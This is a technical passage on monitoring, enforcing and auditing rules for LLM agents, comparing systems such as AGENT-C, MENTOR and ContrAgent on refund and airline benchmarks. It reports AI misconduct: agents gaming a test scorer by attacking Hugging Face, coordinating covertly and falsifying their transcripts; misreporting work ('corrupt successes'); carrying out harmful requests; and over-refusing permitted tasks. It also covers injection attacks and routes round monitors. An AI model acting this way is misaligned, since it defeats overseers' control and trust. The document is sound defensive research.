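*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) uses one set of temporal rules both to reward the agent and to gate its calls. The reward for each finished episode is a score between 0 and 1, the weighted share of rules that the agent kept. To gate calls, software adds each proposed call to the record so far and checks whether the call definitely breaks a rule.

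They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on a reward that gave this score half the weight, then tested it on 360 artificial tasks with arithmetic tools. Its average compliance score rose from 0.56 to 0.78, and its share of correct answers rose from 13% to 57%. The model also improved on workflows that had no counterpart in training. A reward built from temporal rules can therefore teach a model to follow procedures better, although with a score of 0.78 the model still broke many rules.

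A wrong label matters more when rules are enforced on a running agent than in training, where random labelling errors partly cancel over thousands of episodes. In a live conversation, a single error can block a refund that the shop owes the customer or allow one she never agreed to.

The machine also needs a small change before it can act as a gate. It should block the call, stay in its current state and return a message listing what is missing, rather than move to "violated" and stop as it does when used as a reward machine, because the agent can still ask the customer and try again.

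### Rules a monitor can enforce and goals it can't

"Never pay without a yes" is a safety property, a rule that something bad never happens. Every episode that breaks such a rule has a first moment after which nothing that happens later can repair it. Here that moment is a refund call made without a yes, so a monitor can enforce the rule by blocking the call.

"The agent eventually pays the refund" is a completion property. The monitor cannot enforce it by refusing a particular call, because the agent may still pay while the conversation continues. The refund formula combines both kinds of requirement.

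Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, make the difference precise with four verdicts on an unfinished episode. The episode may satisfy a rule permanently, violate it permanently, satisfy it for now, or violate it for now. Take the rule that the agent must send a confirmation message after every refund:

□(pay → ◇message).

Right after the refund, the episode violates the rule, but a later message would still fix the violation. If the conversation ends without that message, the violation becomes final. A monitor that blocks only permanent violations therefore never acts on this rule. Xiao and colleagues prove that, for safety properties, such blocking catches exactly the episodes that would fail a check of the finished record, provided that the environment meets the rule's assumptions. Completion properties need an extra check at the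 end of the episode.

Software can still push the agent towards completion. It can require the message as the agent's next action, which turns the duty into a safety property. It can also refuse to let the agent finish while a duty is open, as Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) do in *MENTOR*. Neither measure can make a customer agree or restore a broken payment service. MENTOR stops refusing once the agent reaches a call limit, because an agent with an impossible task would otherwise never stop.

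Sometimes a call breaks no rule but makes a later violation unavoidable. For example, if the agent must message a customer after a refund, deleting the customer's only address right after paying makes it impossible to send the message. MENTOR finds these calls in advance by treating the task as a game where the agent chooses calls and the environment chooses how the tools respond. It marks every call after which the agent can no longer comply.

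### How AGENT-C stops a refund to the wrong account

AGENT-C is the enforcement system that Kamath and colleagues built. Here is how it handles the PayPal refund that Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted without a guard:

1. The developer writes the rules. One requires the refund to go either to the order's original payment method or to an account whose identifier contains "gift_card". Another requires that, before the agent reads an order, a lookup has returned the ID of the customer who owns it.
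2. AGENT-C translates the rules into first-order logic, which can make statements about all steps or some step. "Before a refund, a confirmation" becomes ∀t (callₜ = refund → ∃t′ < t (callₜ′ = confirm)).
3. During the conversation, AGENT-C keeps a trace. Each entry holds a tool's name, its inputs, its output, and any facts the rules need from the database as it stood just before the call.
4. The model proposes a return and names the PayPal account. AGENT-C extracts the tool's name and arguments from the model's text and checks that the arguments have the right types.
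5. A small function supplied by the tool's developer checks whether the PayPal account is the original payment method and returns "false". The agent need never have looked this up.
6. AGENT-C adds the proposed call to the trace and passes the trace and the rules to Z3, a solver that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. Here they can't, because the account is neither the original one nor a gift card.
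7. AGENT-C discards the call, so the refund tool never runs.
8. The model tries again. With an open-weight model, AGENT-C goes back to the start of the tool's name and makes the rejected choice less likely. Commercial providers don't expose the probabilities this requires, so there AGENT-C sends the whole input again. If the retries run out, it adds an error message to the model's context.

In this test, the agent then refused the PayPal refund and passed the customer to a human.

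AGENT-C's solver looks for at least one continuation that follows the rules. Requiring every continuation to follow them would block almost everything, because an agent can nearly always break some rule later.

AGENT-C is related to reward machines but is not one, because it gives no reward and has no fixed set of states. Its rules compare values such as customer IDs and account numbers, which have no upper limit, and the solver applies the rules to the whole trace. For the refund, however, a labelling function could make those comparisons first, and a machine with four progress states could then refuse the same calls without a solver.

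### Results on τ-bench

Kamath and colleagues used τ-bench's 165 ordinary tasks and added 34 in which the customer tries to get the agent to break a rule. Conformance is the share of episodes in which the agent broke no rule. Utility is the share in which it also completed the task. Both are in per cent:

| Model | Conformance, no guard | Conformance, AGENT-C | Utility, no guard | Utility, AGENT-C |
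|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4 | 100 | 71.8 | 75.2 |
| GPT-5 | 83.7 | 100 | 66.1 | 70.6 |

The averages combine widely different results. Without a guard, Claude kept every rule in 93% of ordinary shop tasks, 70% of ordinary airline tasks and only 24% of adversarial shop tasks. In 29% of the adversarial shop tasks, it carried out the customer's whole harmful request.

The paper's utility averages don't match its separate shop and airline results. Weighting those results by the number of ordinary tasks gives a rise from 66.1% to 69.3% for Claude and from 61.0% to 64.3% for GPT-5. Either way, the guard didn't reduce the amount of useful work. Some of the gain may come from how utility is defined, since an agent that reaches the right result by breaking a rule scores nothing, but can score if a guard stops it from breaking the rule.

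With open-weight models, Kamath and colleagues also tested two other guards. DynaGuard, which failed to stop the disclosure in the camera example, is a language model with 8 billion parameters that reads the policy in English and judges each call. AgentSpec is a language for rules that combine a trigger, a condition and a response. The figures below, in per cent, are for Qwen3-32B in the shop:

| Guard | Conformance | Utility | Harmful requests carried out |
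|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7 | 25.5 | 13.7 |
| DynaGuard | 77.1 | 9.6 | 19.6 |
| AgentSpec | 84.1 | 37.4 | 2.0 |
| AGENT-C | 100 | 53.3 | 0 |

The first two columns cover ordinary tasks and the last covers adversarial ones. In the airline tasks, AgentSpec failed to enforce the limits on cancelling flights. However, with the same model on ordinary airline tasks, AgentSpec had a higher utility than AGENT-C (38.7% versus 35.8%).

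Kamath and colleagues wrote the AgentSpec rules themselves, so the comparison partly measures how well they used a competitor's language. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that AgentSpec appeared at ICSE 2026, a peer-reviewed software engineering conference, and that the results of AGENT-C and several similar systems carry limited weight because of their publication status.

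AGENT-C also adds time. With Qwen3-32B, an ordinary task took 480 seconds on average, compared with 333 without a guard and 494 with DynaGuard. A shop that rents a commercial model also has to start each rejected call from scratch. With Qwen3-8B in the shop, this method discarded about 257 tokens per run, compared with 18 when AGENT-C could back up to the start of the call, and utility was 36.5% instead of 42.1%.

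### What 100% conformance means

These tests measure conformance to the same rules that AGENT-C enforces. A score of 100% therefore shows that the software worked as designed, but not that the agent followed all of the shop's policy, because a rule that nobody wrote down is neither enforced nor tested. The scores of the unguarded agents are more informative, since nothing forced those agents to comply.

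The written rules can enforce less than the policy requires. The policy allows refunds to an existing gift card, but the rule accepts any identifier that contains "gift_card" and relies on the refund tool to reject cards that don't exist. The gap is bigger for consent. Kamath and colleagues added a tool for the agent to record the customer's approval, and the rules require the agent to call it. If the agent misreads a message and records an approval that the customer never gave, the trace still complies with the rules.

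The paper's proof that completed runs comply also rests on assumptions:

- The rules must not contradict one another.
- No other process may change the database while AGENT-C relies on it. If a second agent edits the order between the check and the refund, the check may be out of date. The shop can prevent this by making the check and the refund a single database transaction.
- The run must end normally. Under a rule that requires a later step, AGENT-C allows the earlier call as long as the later one is still possible. If the agent then stops without taking it, the run ends in an error state, which the theorem excludes.

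### Results for newer models

In a paper from October 2026, Anand and colleagues tested models newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, which date from 2025, though only small ones. They report the chance that all five attempts at a task succeed. In a shop adapted from τ²-bench, MENTOR raised this from 21% to 40% for GPT-5.4 mini but only from 23% to 26% for Claude Haiku 4.5, a difference well within the margin of error. In the airline, it rose from 34% to 61% for GPT-5.4 mini and from 55% to 64% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

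These scores stay far below 100% partly because the test is harder. MENTOR enforces rules that Claude Opus 5 drafted from the written manual, but the benchmark uses its own evaluator and also requires the agent to complete the task. An agent can therefore follow every enforced rule and still fail.

Unlike many guards, MENTOR sends a blocked agent the rule that applies and the next call to make. For example, if an agent tries to book a train before checking the distance, the message gives the exact distance check to run. With the other guards in the comparison, agents often repeated the blocked call. Gemma 4's success rate in the shop was 16% without a guard, 19% with either AgentSpec or DynaGuard, and 40% with MENTOR.

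A separate model has to turn the task description and any free-text results into labels. This labelling cost at most 1.2 cents per task in these tests. MENTOR doesn't check what the agent writes to people, and Anand and colleagues say it isn't suitable for tasks that require conversation. It could therefore enforce the order of calls in a refund, but not the requirement that the customer consent.

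### Temporal contracts compiled into automata

ContrAgent, a system Xiao and colleagues published in September 2026, is closer to a reward machine. Its rules are contracts with two parts, both written in temporal logic. The assumption states what the environment must provide, such as a policy service that returns valid authorisations. The guarantee states what the agent must do in return, such as keeping refunds within the authorised limit. When something goes wrong, one can tell from the contract whether the agent or its environment was at fault.

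The logic's basic statements are tests on a call: which tool it names, whether an argument matches a pattern, how often the agent has called the tool, or whether an amount is below a limit. Suppose a contract requires approval before any refund and caps refunds at $42. If the agent has approval and proposes a $50 refund, the test on the amount fails and ContrAgent rejects the call before it runs.

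Each half of a contract corresponds to a finite automaton that reads these test results as labels. ContrAgent keeps counts and totals outside the automaton, so a higher limit doesn't add states. It updates each automaton one step at a time, so a check takes no longer at the end of a long conversation than at the beginning. The output is a verdict rather than the number a reward machine would give. Xiao and colleagues list compiling contracts into reward machines for training as future work.

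They tested ContrAgent on SOPBench, which covers seven customer-service settings, such as a bank and a library, with 40 tasks in each. Some tasks are ones that the rules permit, and others are ones that they forbid. The agent was Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Condition | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks stopped | Median added time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules given | 91% | 32% | – |
| Rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.91 s |
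| A second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.14 s |

The rise from 32% to 98% overstates the benefit, because the agent in the first row never saw the rules. Prompting, the fairer comparison, stopped nearly as many forbidden tasks but made the agent refuse a third of the permitted ones. With more than nine rules per task, the prompted agent completed only 18% of permitted tasks, while the agent with ContrAgent completed all of them.

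Enforcement can keep a weak agent from breaking rules without making it good at the tasks it is allowed to do. On a weaker Gemini model, ContrAgent still stopped 98% of forbidden tasks, while prompting stopped only 45%. However, the share of permitted tasks completed under ContrAgent fell from 90% to 68%.

ContrAgent added about 7% to the time for a typical task, which took about two seconds without a guard. Checking a call against 38 to 65 contracts took about a tenth of a millisecond. Most of the work is therefore in writing and reviewing the contracts, which Xiao and colleagues did with a language model and human inspection. Two of the three researchers work at Sponsio Labs, whose software ContrAgent is built on, and independent researchers have not repeated the tests.

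### Rules that nobody wrote

A monitor can't enforce a rule it doesn't have. When Xiao and colleagues ran their contracts over 5,435 recorded unsafe episodes from SOPBench, the contracts caught 75%. The most influential label was whether the forbidden action had succeeded, and perfect information about it raised the share caught to only 75.4%, so the researchers attribute the gap to missing rules. On recorded episodes from Gemini 2.5 Flash, the contracts caught 55%, although ContrAgent had stopped 98% of forbidden tasks in the live test with the same model. The 98% is therefore a poor estimate of how many violations the contracts would catch elsewhere.

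The best reply is to write the rules for dangerous tools as permissions. A list of forbidden refunds lets through any bad refund that its author didn't think of. The refund machine allows a refund only in u₃, so it blocks the refund call if the agent reaches it by an unexpected route. This doesn't help when the permission itself omits a condition, as the original machine did for customers who changed their minds. The shop discovers each such mistake only through at least one bad refund or a careful review, but the new rule then applies to every later conversation.

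### Blocking legitimate work

Guards can also block work that they should allow. When a model judged each call on SOPBench, the agent completed only 24% of permitted tasks. Exact rules did much better. Xiao and colleagues' contracts wrongly blocked less than 1% of safe episodes for 19 of the 23 models tested, and 4.5% in the worst case.

The response to a violation matters as much as the rule. Elkoussy and Perez tested seven open-weight models with two kinds of gate. The gentler gate blocked a call with a warning but allowed the call if the agent repeated it unchanged. This raised the average compliance score of five models, in one case from 0.60 to 0.87, and slightly lowered it for the other two, which had scored well without a gate. The stricter gate ended the run after three violations of the same rule. According to their results table, it gave three models their lowest scores, because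 they had no chance to recover.

Neither gate is quite right for refunds. The shop should never let an unauthorised refund through just because the agent asked twice, but it has no reason to end the conversation. It can keep refusing the call, explain what is missing, and pass the customer to a human after several failures.

Elkoussy and Perez also warn that stopping a procedure halfway can do harm. If an exchange consists of cancelling one order and placing another, blocking only the second call leaves the customer with no order. The monitor should check both calls before the first one runs, or the shop should combine them into one tool that makes both changes or neither.

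### Actions outside the monitored tools

An agent can bypass a check on the refund tool if it can also move money through a web browser or a command line. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes reliable records of where data came from as a prerequisite for enforcing rules that depend on earlier events. A shop can partly address these problems by putting the check inside the payment service, which every transfer must go through, and by giving the agent no other credentials.

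Text is harder to control than tool calls. Xiao and colleagues also tested their contracts on recorded attacks that hid instructions in emails and web pages. Of the attacks that got through, 82% involved no malicious tool call, so a gate on tool calls can't catch them. Some only distracted the agent from its task, and others made it write something harmful in its reply.

A monitor can keep private information from the agent. If it blocks the agent from reading an order before authentication, the agent has no order details to disclose. Once the agent has legitimately read the order, only a check on its messages can stop it from disclosing the details to the wrong person.

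### If better models follow the rules unaided

Stronger models seem to break fewer rules. In the SOPBench recordings that Xiao and colleagues sampled, 14 episodes from GPT-5 were unsafe, compared with 417 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model. In Elkoussy and Perez's test, the two models that did slightly worse with a gate were already among the best at following procedures. None of these studies tested a flagship commercial model from 2026, so the strongest current agents could break rules much less often, even without enforcement, than any figure here.

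But to show with 95% confidence that an agent pays without authorisation in fewer than 1 in 100,000 episodes, the shop would need about 300,000 test episodes without a violation. It would have to repeat the tests for each new model, and fraudsters may be harder to deal with than ordinary test customers. By contrast, the check on the refund call takes a fraction of a millisecond and works the same way whichever model proposes the call.

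That argument is strongest for a few irreversible actions with clear conditions. The shop can check the refund with three flags and a comparison of account numbers, so it hardly needs a solver or a library of contracts. The argument is weakest for rules that require judgement, such as deciding whether a customer's hesitant reply counts as consent, because a better agent may read the message more accurately than the guard does.

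## Auditing the record: whether the agent succeeded in a permitted way

A guard on the refund call stops only the violations that somebody wrote a rule for. To find out how many of its completed refunds followed the policy, a shop has to examine the finished conversations, including those from before it installed the guard. The final database doesn't show whether a refund followed the policy, as the example in the introduction showed.

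### Two refunds with the same final database

Suppose the agent handles Mei Davis's return twice. The first time, it finds her account by name and postcode. The second time, the customer gives only an order number and the agent skips authentication. Everything else is the same.

| What happens | First episode | Second episode |
|---|---|---|
| The agent finds the account | *auth*: u₀ to u₁ | Doesn't happen |
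| The agent reads the order | *read*: u₁ to u₂ | *read*: u₀ to "violated" |
| The customer agrees to the details | *yes*: u₂ to u₃ | The machine has stopped |
| The agent refunds 54.04 to the credit card | *pay*: u₃ to "completed" | The machine has stopped |
| Score on the final database | 1 | 1 |
| Score from the refund machine | 1 | 0 |

Both scores are episode-level rewards, but only the second depends on the order of events. People often call any episode-level reward an "outcome reward", which can wrongly suggest that the reward depends only on the final result.

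*Encouraging Good Processes Without the Need for Good Answers* (Li, Hu and Wang, 2025) trained search agents with one reward per episode, based on the whole sequence of tool calls. A judge model decided whether the calls had gathered enough information to answer the question. On 925 hand-labelled episodes, this judgement was right 74.6% of the time, compared with 65.3% for a judgement of the final answer. The reward did not check whether the calls were permitted, so an agent that read an order before authenticating the customer could still earn it.

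### How many successful episodes broke a rule

*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) re-scored τ-bench episodes from three models. GPT-5 judged the episodes using the policy, the task's expected result and the full transcript. A success counted as "corrupt" if it failed any of six tests: the agent had to follow the policy in its actions, describe the policy correctly, report data correctly, do what it claimed to have done, respect the customer's wishes and answer the customer's questions.

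| Model and setting | Successes | Successes passing all six tests | Share of successes that were corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, shop | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, shop | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Mistral-Large-3, shop | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

The new scores also change which model looks better. In the shop, Mistral beat Kimi on the original score but scored lower than Kimi once corrupt successes no longer counted.

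Much of this corruption consists of false statements, which the refund machine doesn't check. The airline breakdown implies that GPT-5 made about 13 errors in which its actions broke the policy, Kimi 14 and Mistral 23. Even if each error occurred in a different episode, only about 11%, 15% and 29% of their airline successes would involve forbidden actions.

People reviewed all 131 corrupt airline successes and confirmed about 94–95% of them. They did not give the same review to the successes that the judge had passed, so the number of missed violations is unknown. GPT-5 also judged its own episodes, and judge models can favour their own output.

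Yu (2026), in *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, used fixed rules instead of a judge and found fewer violations. In one set of airline runs without a guard, 10 of 189 successes (about 5%) broke a rule. In runs by another model, Gemma 4, 17 of 98 did. According to Yu, the low figure arises because a forbidden change to the database often makes the final database wrong too, so the episode fails anyway. Procedural scoring adds little in such cases, but it adds more when the forbidden step doesn't change the database, such as reading an order too early.

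The same work includes results from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in emails and other data that the agent reads. Of 570 successes, 71 contained an apparent violation, but in 26 of those 71, the rules flagged an action that the user had requested. Without those cases, the share falls from about 12% to 8%.

Elkoussy and Perez found a much wider gap between results and procedure in a test with artificial arithmetic tools. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer 94.4% of the time but passed only 15.3% of the checks on the overall order of its calls. One likely reason is that models made several calls at once when the procedure required one at a time. That may be harmless in arithmetic, but a shop can't let an agent ask for consent and pay in the same step.

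Even an exact rule depends on how its author reads the policy. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) measured how often an unguarded agent's changes to airline bookings broke the rules. The violation rate was 66.3% if every change needed its own confirmation, but 36.8% if one "yes" could cover several changes. A shop has to settle how it reads its own policy before it compares violation rates between agents or between months.

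### Three auditors for the same log

For the second refund episode, the refund machine returns the step number, the label *read* and the state u₀. This is enough to identify the broken rule, but the machine stops at that step, so the audit would miss a later payment made without consent. An auditor should therefore run a separate small automaton for each rule, such as one for each clause of the refund formula. Each continues to the end of the log even if another has found a violation.

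A checking program could keep a flag for authentication and report that the flag was still false when the order tool ran. With the same rule and labels, it gives the same verdict as the automaton, but the automaton produces its record of states without extra code.

A language-model judge returns a verdict and a written explanation. It can detect problems that nobody defined a label for, such as an agent pressing a hesitant customer to agree.

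| | Automaton | Checking program | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence returned | Step, label and state at the violation | Whatever the programmer chose to record | A verdict and an explanation, which may be wrong |
| Same verdict on a second run | Always, if the labels are the same | Always, if it uses no model | Usually |
| What it misses | Events without a label | Conditions that nobody coded | Some clear violations, even with the full transcript |
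| Main cost | Writing rules and labels | Writing code and tests | Model calls, and people to check the verdicts |

Elkoussy and Perez ran a logical rule and a judge over 1,917 records of agents answering questions about computer code. The rule accepted an answer if every name and number in it had appeared in a tool's output. The judge decided whether the record supported every claim. The rule and the judge agreed on 77.6% of the records, but both rejected most answers, so chance alone would have produced about 75% agreement. The rule accepted 20.9% of the answers, compared with 6.4% for the judge. The rule also accepted refusals, because an answer with no names or numbers gave it nothing to check.

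Fixed rules take as little computation in an audit as in enforcement. But in tests by Yu and colleagues, using a model to check each change during the conversation made conversations take 74% longer. That delay matters less in an overnight audit, although the shop still pays for the model calls.

Writing the rules takes more work. When a language model drafted them from the policy, 37% of the candidate airline rules and 13% of the shop rules had structural faults, so software had to repair or reject them. One draft turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a ban on every tool, including the lookups that authenticate the user. An audit with that rule would have reported a violation in every valid refund.

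### How far to trust a judge

A judge model can give consistent verdicts that are wrong. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) ran 2,160 airline and shop episodes from τ²-bench and gave them to a judge model. The judge gave the same verdict twice on 98.2% of episodes, but it agreed with the benchmark's own score, which is based on the final database, on only 56.2%.

People confirmed 11 episodes in which the agent had made a change that the policy didn't allow. In one, it cancelled an airline booking it should have refused to cancel, and the conversation ended politely. The judge passed 10 or 11 of these episodes, depending on how much information it had. A stronger judge passed six. When given the policy document, it failed all 11, but it also failed most of the correct episodes.

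A simple rule with no model call also caught all 11. It compared whether the task called for a database change with whether the agent had made one. The rule used the benchmark's answer key to determine whether a change was called for. A shop has no answer key for a live conversation, so its auditor must work out from earlier events whether the refund was allowed.

*Claw-Eval* (2026) gave its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, the full transcript with every tool call and the source code of the grading program. The judge still missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that the program found by matching the calls' arguments. When it was also given the system's audit logs, it missed the same 12 and raised two more false alarms.

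Other judges err in the opposite direction. *PROBE* (2026) compared a judge with people on 207 decisions about policies that require interpretation. People found 42 violations. The judge caught 38 of them but also reported 121 that people rejected. If 100 of a shop's 10,000 conversations broke a rule, a judge with the same error rates would catch about 90 of them and raise about 7,260 false alarms. Staff who read only the flagged conversations would still have to read about 7,350 of the 10,000.

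The best result for judges comes from *SkillForgeBench* (2026), in which GPT-5.5, at a very high reasoning setting, answered specific questions about how an agent had carried out a task. It agreed with people on about 96% of 941 decisions. Two runs of the judge differed on 3.3%, which is close to the rate at which it disagreed with people. This is strong evidence that a current model can be a good auditor if the questions are specific enough. But if each episode required 20 such answers and errors were independent, about half of all episodes would contain a wrong answer.

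Long transcripts are harder for a model to judge. *Parsing the Stream* (2026) cites a score of roughly 11% for the best model on TRAIL, a test of judging agents' records. That figure may not reflect how well newer models perform. But a judge also has to keep track of which events have already happened, and the earlier tests showed that models do this worse as their input grows.

#### Testing the auditor

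The share of faulty runs that a judge flags can be misleading. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) inserted faults into correct runs and showed a judge only the request and the final reply. Four types of fault left the reply unchanged, so the judge saw the same text for the faulty run as for the original. It still flagged 34–76% of these faulty runs, but it flagged the originals just as often.

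Mohammadi recommends giving the judge clean runs and faulty copies of them, then subtracting the share of clean runs it flags from the share of faulty copies it flags. A shop can do this with its own logs by taking valid refunds, removing the authentication step from a copy of each, and giving both versions to the auditor. An exact automaton should flag every faulty copy and none of the originals.

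Testing with artificial faults won't show whether a rule blocks legitimate work that its author didn't anticipate, so the shop still has to test each rule on recorded conversations. Yu and colleagues did this and found a rule that would have blocked 95.9% of the calls it covered in successful runs.

### Events that nobody named

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the attack seemed mainly aimed at understanding how the test's scorer worked. A written rule against contacting systems outside the test could have flagged the attack, and a rule against agents communicating with one another could have flagged the coordination that preceded it. But the second rule needs a label for communication, and few people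 would have thought beforehand to label the method the agents used, which was to exchange messages through a shared store of software packages never meant for that purpose. Some agents also falsified small parts of their own transcripts, so an automaton that read only those transcripts could have received false labels. The outside investigators had over a thousand very long transcripts to examine and left much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

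A shop can reduce both problems. If the payment service writes its own log, an agent can't hide a refund by changing its transcript. As in enforcement, it also helps to write the rules as a list of permitted actions, because the auditor can then flag anything not on the list, including actions nobody predicted. The shop will get some false alarms whenever it adds a tool.

The auditor also needs the original log rather than a summary. Im tested three guards that read a digest of the evidence before each change, and together they did not significantly reduce forbidden changes. In the episodes Im traced, the digest had omitted the order's status and the customer's authentication, so the guards rejected valid requests. An audit based on that digest would have wrongly reported violations.

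### What a record of states can show

A useful audit entry for the second refund episode would give the time of the order lookup, the label *read*, the state u₀ and the rule that authentication must come first. A manager can check that entry by reading only the steps before the lookup.

The final state is informative even when the agent broke no rule. Cao and colleagues found that after a customer confirmed a change, GPT-5 sometimes promised to make it but never issued the call. If this happened with a refund, the machine would end in u₃, and the shop could search its records for that state to find every customer who agreed to a refund and didn't get one.

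The record doesn't show why the agent broke the rule or what happened inside the model. The entry for the second episode is the same whether the agent overlooked the policy, misunderstood it or followed a fraudster's instructions. An investigator can look for clues in the agent's written reasoning, as METR's investigators did, but that reasoning may leave out what influenced the action.

The record also omits any harm that has no label. If the agent gives Mei Davis the wrong deadline for returning another item, the refund machine still ends in "completed". False statements about policy made up between 26% and 48% of the errors that Cao and colleagues counted in the airline's corrupt successes, depending on the model. A judge or a person has to look for such statements.

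An automaton that restarts with each episode also can't detect patterns across episodes. A fraudster who obtains forty small refunds under different names could leave a valid record each time. To find such cases, the shop has to compare payment accounts across conversations, which an ordinary database query can do.

### What the EU's record-keeping rule requires

The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires that high-risk AI systems "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it in use. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, the article lists minimum contents, such as the times of each use and the people who verified the results. It doesn't require formal rules, such as temporal logic or an automaton, or a verdict on each episode.

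The duty will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses in Annex III, which include recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems under Annex I, which covers products such as medical devices. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* identifies Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 as the law that set these later dates.

An ordinary refund agent probably isn't high-risk under the Act, but a shop still has a practical reason to begin with the logs, because it can write a rule next year and apply it to this year's refunds if the log contains the events the rule needs. If the shop never recorded whether an account lookup succeeded, no auditor can reliably work out later which customers the agent authenticated.
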